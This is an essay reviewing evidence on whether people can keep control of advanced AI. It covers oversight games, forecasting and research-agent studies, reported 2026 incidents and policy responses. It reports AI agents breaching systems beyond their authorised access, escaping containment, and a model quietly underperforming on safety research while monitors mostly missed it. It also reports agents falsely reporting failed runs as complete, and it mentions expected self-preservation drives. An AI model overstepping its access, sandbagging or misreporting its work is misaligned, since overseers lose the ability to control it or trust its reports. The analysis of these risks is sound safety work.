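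Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra capability helps overseers more than opponents. Such oversight still isn't safe when the overseer is far less capable than its opponent. If skill at oversight depends heavily on capability, a much weaker overseer will be much worse at it.

### Chains of overseers

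Some developers hope to oversee much stronger AI systems by working up to them in small steps. People would check a slightly stronger AI until they trusted it, then use it to check the next one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole process succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Whether a chain of overseers helps depends on how much the task favours the overseer. Suppose that each point of general capability adds one point in the game for both sides. If the gap is 400 points and neither side has an advantage from the game itself, a direct check succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. Adding one model halfway creates two links with gaps of 200 points. Each link succeeds about 24 per cent of the time, so both succeed only about 6 per cent of the time, which is worse than the direct check.

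Now suppose the gap is 1,000 points, but the overseer has a head start of 600 in the game. A direct check again succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. With five links, each gap is only 200 points, so the head start puts the overseer 400 points ahead and each link succeeds about 91 per cent of the time. All five succeed about 62 per cent of the time.

Chains can therefore achieve a great deal, but only where overseers have an advantage against an AI of equal capability. A success rate of 62 per cent would be far too low for overseeing a superintelligence. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour. Their calculation also treats the links as separate games, whereas in practice an overseer that wrongly trusted one AI would let it check the next.

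Developers would have to repeat the process for new systems. If each round of oversight has a 10 per cent chance of failing and a failure is permanent, the chance of still having control drops below half after seven rounds. Engels and colleagues use the term "control half-life" for the time it takes this chance to fall to half, which depends on how often rounds occur and how risky each one is.

### From games to deployed systems

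The overseers in these games were language models from early 2025 or before, and their opponents are also old now. The opponents misbehaved because the researchers told them to. An AI that had learned bad goals in training might behave differently, for example by waiting until it expected to succeed. Engels and colleagues also point out that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and that the faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. In Debate, two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes.

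Companies can also use protections that the games lacked. In Backdoor Code, the overseer only read the program and gave a verdict. A software company can also restrict what a program may access and release it to a few users first, which can limit the harm from a fault the reviewer misses. But a deployed AI may take millions of actions, and an overseer that catches most of the dangerous ones could still miss one that causes serious harm.

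The games are most useful for showing how oversight changes over the range of capability gaps that researchers can create. Researchers could widen this range now by pairing a very weak overseer with the newest model. If success fell smoothly as the gap grew, they would have some basis for predicting results at larger gaps. But people understand these games and can score them, even when the gap is wide. A superintelligence might do harm in a way that no human had thought to look for, and the lines fitted to game results contain no information about that.

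### Forecasting

The games provide little evidence of how far AI will surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events is more directly relevant.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has tested this repeatedly by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average lead of the professionals in each round:

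| Round | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The 20-point lead was very unlikely to be luck, since Metaculus gave it a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 29 points. The latest lead is a statistical tie, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94 per cent of the time by chance alone. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous round. The choice of bots also mattered, because a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

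The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots, shows a similar change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring contest and a bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer contest by 20 August. AFP reported that AI systems held the top two places when it ended in September, and that no AI had won the Cup before. Each contest has only about 50 questions, so luck plays a large part. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

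Another comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records, but the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI that follows market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. It also says it has not found AI equal to its own forecasters, though its sample is small, and fairly points out that the Metaculus contests include only short-term questions.

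A tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people. If people are near the limit of what anyone can forecast, improving bots should catch up with them and then level off. Otherwise, the bots will overtake them. The results so far fit both possibilities. If bots and professionals stay level for several more rounds while AI improves elsewhere, that would support the idea of a limit. A clear and lasting lead for the bots would refute the prediction.

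A better test would be to give some professionals the bots' forecasts and see whether they could improve them. If they could, "people with AI" would still be more capable than AI alone, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Otherwise, people would no longer add anything to the AI's forecasts, as is already the case in chess.

Once the outcome is known, people can also check a forecaster who is better than they are. This is encouraging for oversight, but a forecasting bot's good record on questions that resolve within a few months is little help to an overseer who must decide today whether to approve a plan that might do harm in ten years.

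### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to their essay, says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. That claim was premature for forecasting, and whether it holds for persuasion depends on what counts as acting against one's self-interest.

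An experiment can measure precisely how far a conversation with an AI shifts people's political opinions, especially if thousands take part, but participants lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey. In a test of the prediction, participants would have to lose something they valued if they gave in, and the AI would have to outperform skilled human persuaders. Researchers can raise the stakes above the £20 in the test that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised, but they cannot ethically let an AI try to ruin people.

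The average effect may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose an AI could persuade only one overseer in 1,000 to give it forbidden access. If it approached 500 overseers, the chance that at least one would agree would be about 39 per cent. A company could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve such access. If their decisions were independent, only one pair in a million would agree, and the AI's chance of persuading at least one of 500 pairs would be about 0.05 per cent. But the decisions might not be independent, because one convinced overseer could help convince the other.

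Even a good experiment on persuasion would give only a lower limit on the danger, because it would test what current models can do to willing participants in a short time. An AI that worked with its overseers for years could learn which arguments moved each of them. The result would be more informative if persuasion stopped improving as models became more capable, since that would suggest a limit like the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect in forecasting.

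### Open-ended research

AI does worse at work that requires deciding what to ask and recognising when an approach has failed than at forecasting questions, which have definite answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers about AI that had been submitted to a leading conference. For each paper, they gave an agent the central question, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

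The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents began with reasonable ideas but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak tests. They left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

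Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote the study, and its result supports their view of AI. But 12 collaborators made predictions beforehand, which gives some reason to take the result seriously. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance of at least a weak acceptance, which was somewhat too optimistic about the research. Most who answered also expected errors that the agent could not fix, which was too pessimistic about the engineering.

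In the same study, the agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults the human experts later considered most serious. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. If AI can recognise bad research more easily than it can produce good research, overseers could use it to check systems more capable than themselves. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally reliable, so a proper test would need good papers too.

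Other results suggest that overseers should be careful about what they accept as evidence of success. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that 641 of 849 failed runs in one coding tool ended with a message saying the work was complete, so an overseer who relied on those messages would have missed about three-quarters of the failures. The same survey describes an experiment in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than those of human researchers, but the advantage disappeared when experts carried out the ideas. The reviewers had the expertise to judge the ideas, but a proposal gave them much less to go on than a finished project would have.

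This evidence suggests that in mid-2026 people still had better judgement than AI and could use it to oversee AI systems. It does not show how long this advantage will last. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models. An AI that is poor at choosing research questions could still be dangerous in other areas, for example if it is very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

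### How fast the gap may grow

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

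The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

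Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments grows no faster, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as research advances. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about 12, but Cotra's calculation depends on its simple assumptions.

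These findings are compatible with the rejected papers. Researchers at Anthropic can choose the questions and leave much of the engineering to AI, whereas Kirgis and colleagues left both to the agents. If AI remains poor at choosing questions, the need for human judgement may eventually limit how much the company can speed up its research. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year.

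METR's estimate covers only one side of the capability gap. The same AI could help overseers, and if it helped them as much as it helped developers, the gap might not grow any faster. However, METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and many oversight questions do not have them. Suppose AI improves by 10 points a year and its overseers by 8, so the gap grows by 2 points a year. If AI progress then doubles to 20 points a year but overseers improve by only 12, the gap grows by 8 points a year, four times as fast as before.

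Faster progress also leaves less time to find out whether oversight still works. If a new generation of models arrives every six months instead of every year, overseers have half as long to test each model. Seven rounds of oversight then take three and a half years instead of seven, so overseers could keep the same control half-life only by making each round safer.

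## How well organisations are controlling AI now

Experiments on oversight measure how well people could control AI, but actual control also depends on what organisations do. Pessimists expect competition to make companies neglect the safeguards they have. Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to take basic precautions because customers avoid AI that makes too many mistakes, but they later admitted they had been too confident. The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far, although much of it comes from the companies themselves.

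### Employers who know less than their employees

Economists call a similar difficulty the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. For example, a driver who takes a car to a garage usually can't tell whether the brakes need replacing, or whether the mechanic has replaced them.

Principals can watch their agents more closely or pay them by results, but paying by results can backfire. A school that pays teachers according to test scores gives them a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out. AI developers have the same difficulty when they reward a model for scoring well in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists this problem, known as reward hacking, among the misbehaviours that become more serious as models become more capable.

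In some ways, a developer can check a model more thoroughly than an employer can check an employee. The developer can give the model the same task thousands of times, record everything it does, and inspect the activity inside its network.

In other ways a developer is worse off than an employer. If one employee in 100 is dishonest, a company with 1,000 employees has about ten dishonest ones, and the other 990 might report them. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1 per cent chance of having bad goals, the expected number of bad copies is also ten, but either none of the copies has bad goals or all of them do. If all of them do, there is no honest copy to report the others. An employer can also threaten to dismiss or sue a dishonest employee, but these threats may have no effect on an AI.

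The principal–agent problem also arises between AI companies and the public. Governments rely on companies to report how their models behave, but the companies know far more than any regulator and profit from moving quickly. People could lose control of AI because a model misleads its developer, or because the developer tells the public too little or too late.

### The incidents of 2026

The most serious publicly known incident happened in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the attack compromised accounts across four services and led to a Senate investigation.

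By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, so the public usually learned of them months later. In June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, but OpenAI did not notify the government until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported.

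OpenAI either took months to discover the breach or waited to report it, so the people responsible for the portal did not know until September that they had anything to repair. Recovery from a failure depends on someone detecting it in time, and this breach caused little harm mainly because of what the agent did, not because people responded quickly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three of the incidents. Staff came across the transcripts containing the fourth only while collecting material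 for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other incident as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, although Anthropic relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude. The episode is also a good argument for outside scrutiny, because METR's request for records exposed a gap that the company's own search had missed.

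Government testers also made a mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test of the model Claude Mythos 5 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, which was the institute's normal practice for such tests but no longer is. The 21 per cent rate does not apply to ordinary use, because AISI asked the model to attack a simulated network and ran the test without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

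These figures are hard to turn into a general failure rate. A rising number of published incidents could mean that agents are misbehaving more often, that companies are running more agents, or that people are looking harder for incidents. An airline that encourages pilots to report near misses will record more of them than one that punishes reporting, but may well be safer.

People did not permanently lose the ability to stop the agents in any of these cases. Several incidents involved mistakes that any competent engineer would recognise, such as accidentally connecting a test to the internet. These mistakes support both the optimists' belief that familiar precautions would prevent many failures and the pessimists' belief that organisations will not reliably take those precautions, even when safety is their main business.

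### From an alert to a shutdown

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so some runs in which models used tools went unmonitored. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within the next 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

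On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements were introduced, a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. An alert went out within 15 minutes and somebody acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reports.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

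OpenAI now has a central system for stopping jobs. The company's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself goes down. In September, a shutdown this fast would have cut the total delay from about 2 hours 48 minutes to less than 20 minutes, if staff had decided to stop the run as soon as they acknowledged the alert.

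Most of the time needed to stop an AI now goes on detecting a problem and deciding what to do. Under the rules from August, an alert and a decision could together take an hour. An AI working 50 times as fast as people, the speed in Aguirre's example, could do more than a week's work in that hour. A faster off-switch would not shorten that delay, so staff would need either automatic stops that they trust or strict limits on what a model can do before a person checks its work.

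The two pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes give up valuable time for safety. But both followed an incident, and a company can respond by pausing only if the incident leaves it able to.

### Poor work on safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI described a subtler failure in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's most capable models, abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they described it as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

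OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks were uncomfortable, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. A manager can argue with an employee who objects openly, or give the task to somebody else, but can't do either if the employee hides the objection and quietly does the job badly.

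OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. A monitor can look for attempts to enter a forbidden system, but poor work looks much the same whether a model is unable or unwilling to do better. Researchers could measure the gap in performance because they had matched the tasks and could grade the work, which employers can rarely do with people. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

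The finding matters because companies want AI to help overseers keep up. OpenAI expects models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. At the rates in this test, a company that used the same model for both kinds of research would get 60 per cent more done on capabilities than on safety. The capability gap could then widen even if nobody chose to neglect safety.

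Monitoring may also become less effective in general. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models. Developers commonly have one advanced model review another's actions and written reasoning, so they depend on the reasoning being honest and the reviewer being reliable.

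### Teams of agents

Companies also run AI agents in teams, and a team can act less safely than one agent working alone. Srinivasan and colleagues studied why in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), using software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also find in groups of people. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

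Adding agents can make a check less likely. Suppose an agent working alone checks for a certain danger 90 per cent of the time. If ten agents share the work and each independently checks only 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one checks is about 65 per cent.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that it helped to name one agent as safety lead or have a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help. The remedies that worked take little effort, and hospitals and building sites have long used similar ones. They address carelessness, but if every agent in the team is a copy of a model with bad goals, the safety lead has those goals too.

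The result also counts against the common hope that many advanced AI systems will keep each other in check. Agents that can criticise each other will not necessarily do so when it matters, so somebody has to design the team so that they do.

### What outside reviewers can see

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

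Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. If the company were wrong about the misalignment, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

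Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" claim with four weaker ones, two of which are only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". As with combined safeguards, several weak pieces of evidence make a strong case only if their errors are independent. But a model that can recognise tests may pass them all because it recognises them. Anthropic lists this possibility among its own report's limitations.

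In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that it was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

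The reason for the rating matters more than the rating itself. If the models are safe mainly because of what they cannot yet do, their record so far does not show that the safeguards are good, and the margin of safety will shrink as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

The review was fairly brief, and METR's reviewers based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

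A second assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more of the company's private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days after the review, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of its current models.

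Outside review therefore adds something, but its value to the public depends on what the company lets reviewers publish. The companies removed little that mattered to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic removed far more from the November assessment of its research pace, but METR had the right to tell readers this and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic's fear of speeding up other developers is a real safety concern as well as a commercial one.

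In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants companies and investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence. Other companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could form their own views, and readers could tell whether an evaluator was competent or merely friendly to the company. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls rigorous safety arguments an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as strong as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

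### Competition

The people who decide how much safety is enough at a company are also responsible for its commercial success. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

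Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The withdrawal is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But if a company can drop a safeguard when it becomes hard to keep, the safeguard does not protect people when they need it.

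Safety measures use a significant amount of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. At that rate, a company with 120 units of computing power could use only 100 for AI work, while a rival that didn't monitor its models could use all 120.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) concludes that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. Benton has worked in the industry and was about to join METR, so he is well informed but not neutral.

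Companies have nevertheless slowed down more than one would expect from competition alone. Besides its pauses, OpenAI delayed the release of Astra because the model could attack computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the leading companies also signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause.

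A joint slowdown would remove most of the disadvantage of being careful. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, and he has since proposed shared limits on capability. Rivals may find it hard to agree, and competition law, which exists to stop companies from agreeing to hold back products, may prevent them from doing so. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Governments may have to permit or require a slowdown before companies can arrange one without legal risk.

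### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people might lose control of society even if every company controlled its own models. It observes that institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions can prosper without most people and will have less reason to consider what people want.

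This can happen even if every AI does as it is told. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a government relies on AI advice because the advice is good. The changes also reinforce each other. As companies earn more from AI and less from human workers, they have more reason to lobby for laws that suit automated businesses, and people with lower incomes have fewer means to resist. Since each decision is sensible for whoever makes it, better control of individual systems does not solve the problem.

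Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, and many give citizens little say. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government comes to depend less on taxes.

In a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman says such changes may be hard to resist because companies run by AI could operate much faster than those run by people. They would also be easier to manage, since AI does not need the same motivation or pay. He expects armies and governments to face the same pressure. Even a small advantage would be enough over time. If an AI-run company grows by 10 per cent a year and an equally large human-run one by 5 per cent, the AI-run company is twice as large after 15 years.

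Schulman tentatively proposes a "leash", which would require an AI to get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as dismissing somebody or spending a large sum. The person would have to understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits, unlike the reviewers who click through decisions they do not understand. The AI might therefore first have to teach the person the background and even quiz them. It could still do minor tasks without asking.

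He acknowledges that there would be strong pressure to drop the leash, because it slows everything down. Regulators might also extend it to protect jobs, much as trade unions have kept conductors on New York's subway trains, and society would then lose many of the benefits of AI. The proposal also assumes that developers have largely solved alignment, because the model itself would enforce the leash.

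*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, have other ways to get the work done, and maintain institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition gradually weakens these safeguards. The incident reports of 2026 can't settle this disagreement, because they cover cases where agents did something wrong, and gradual disempowerment could happen without any such cases.

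### Regulation and outside auditors

Regulation has ended similar races before. Steamboat owners in nineteenth-century America competed on speed, and boiler explosions killed many passengers. The historian John Burke recounts in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838 and a much stricter one in 1852, and deaths then fell. A rule that applies to every company removes the advantage of breaking it, as long as inspectors catch violators. Such a rule could also let companies keep Schulman's leash on their AI without losing to competitors, at least within one country.

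The example also shows that regulation needs time to correct mistakes and a way to identify danger. Congress took 14 years to correct its first attempt at regulating boilers. It could do so because even a terrible explosion left the rest of the country able to respond. Inspectors could also examine a boiler and know roughly what made it dangerous. Nobody yet has an equally good test for an AI model, and AI developers can move work between countries.

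Lawmakers have begun to ask for evidence. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a U.S. Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The commitments implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September, and they do not bind developers in other countries.

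Hiring an auditor creates another principal–agent problem, because the public relies on the auditor's honesty but the company pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that these auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected polluted less. The six AI companies are to hire their own auditors, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

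## What the answer should mean for safety research

A control method protects nobody if companies do not use it, so the record of 2026 matters to researchers choosing what to work on as well as to regulators. People who agree about whether control is possible can still disagree about research priorities, because those also depend on other premises.

### From possible to worth working on

The case for working on control needs four premises:

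1. People can keep control of the AI systems that matter.
2. More research would make control likelier or cheaper.
3. Organisations would use the results.
4. No other use of the same effort would do more good.

The second premise can fail because control is too easy. If Timothy Lee is right that existing methods can keep AI agents in check, companies need new research less than they need managers who insist on using those methods. If people already have a 95 per cent chance of keeping control, research can raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points. If control is impossible, research can't raise it at all. Research can help most if control is possible but people would probably fail to achieve it with what they know now.

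The third premise looks weaker after the incidents of 2026. OpenAI had monitors but left some training runs unmonitored, and a better monitor would not have helped with those runs. Research can still make companies more likely to adopt safeguards, for example by reducing the computing power that monitoring needs. A company has less reason to skip monitoring if it uses 5 per cent as much computing power as the company's models rather than 20 per cent.

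The fourth premise depends on what other people are working on. If 1,000 people work on control and ten work on ways to verify an international agreement, the next person might do more good by joining the ten, even if control matters more overall. It also depends on that person's skills, since a treaty lawyer and a programmer would not be equally useful in both fields.

So the feasibility of control is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to justify working on it. Even if advanced AI can't be controlled, the research could still keep weaker systems in check or delay a disaster. Yampolskiy grants part of this. In September 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that current safeguards give people more time, though he warned that a system might already be dangerous while its developers were still testing it.

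### An illustrative model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a unit of effort on control research adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome if control is feasible, and nothing if it isn't. The same effort on restraint, such as work on laws and treaties, adds 1 point either way. If $p$ is the probability that control is feasible, control research adds $4p$ points on average, so it is the better choice when $p$ is above 25 per cent.

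Control research might also do harm if control is infeasible, by giving companies and governments false confidence. If this costs 1 point, control research wins only when

$$4p-(1-p)>1$$

and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. The table adds the possibility that organisations ignore half of what researchers produce, which halves the benefit:

| Assumption | Control research wins if feasibility is likelier than |
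|---|---|
| It adds 4 points if control is feasible | 25% |
| It also costs 1 point if control is infeasible | 40% |
| It costs nothing, but organisations use only half the results | 50% |
| It costs 1 point if control is infeasible, and organisations use only half the results | 67% |
| It adds only half a point if control is feasible | Never |

In the last case, restraint is a better choice than control research even if control is certainly feasible. In the first case, someone who gives control only a 30 per cent chance of being possible should still work on it. Two people who both put the chance at 35 per cent could also want different research, because only one of them worries about false confidence.

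The model assigns restraint the same value whether or not control is feasible. This is doubtful, because nearly everything depends on restraint if control is infeasible. If a unit of restraint were worth 3 points in that case and 1 point otherwise, the 25 per cent threshold would become 50 per cent.

The first researchers to work on a problem also tend to achieve more than later ones. Suppose control is 60 per cent likely to be feasible, and that successive units of research would add 4, 3, 2 and 1 points if control is feasible. Their expected benefits are then 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 points. The first three units have a higher expected benefit than restraint but the fourth does not, so the best plan includes both research and restraint.

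Restraint might make control feasible by limiting AI to a level where overseers can keep up. If so, work on restraint and work on control make each other more valuable, and it is misleading to treat them as rivals.

### What experts disagree about

Experts disagree widely about how likely it is that advanced AI can be controlled. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academic researchers, and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated and that people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved. Experts in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control without anyone intending it.

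| Statement | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

The experts agreed much more on the need to take catastrophic risks seriously than on whether people could control AI. Many therefore did not think that someone needed a settled view on control to be concerned about catastrophe.

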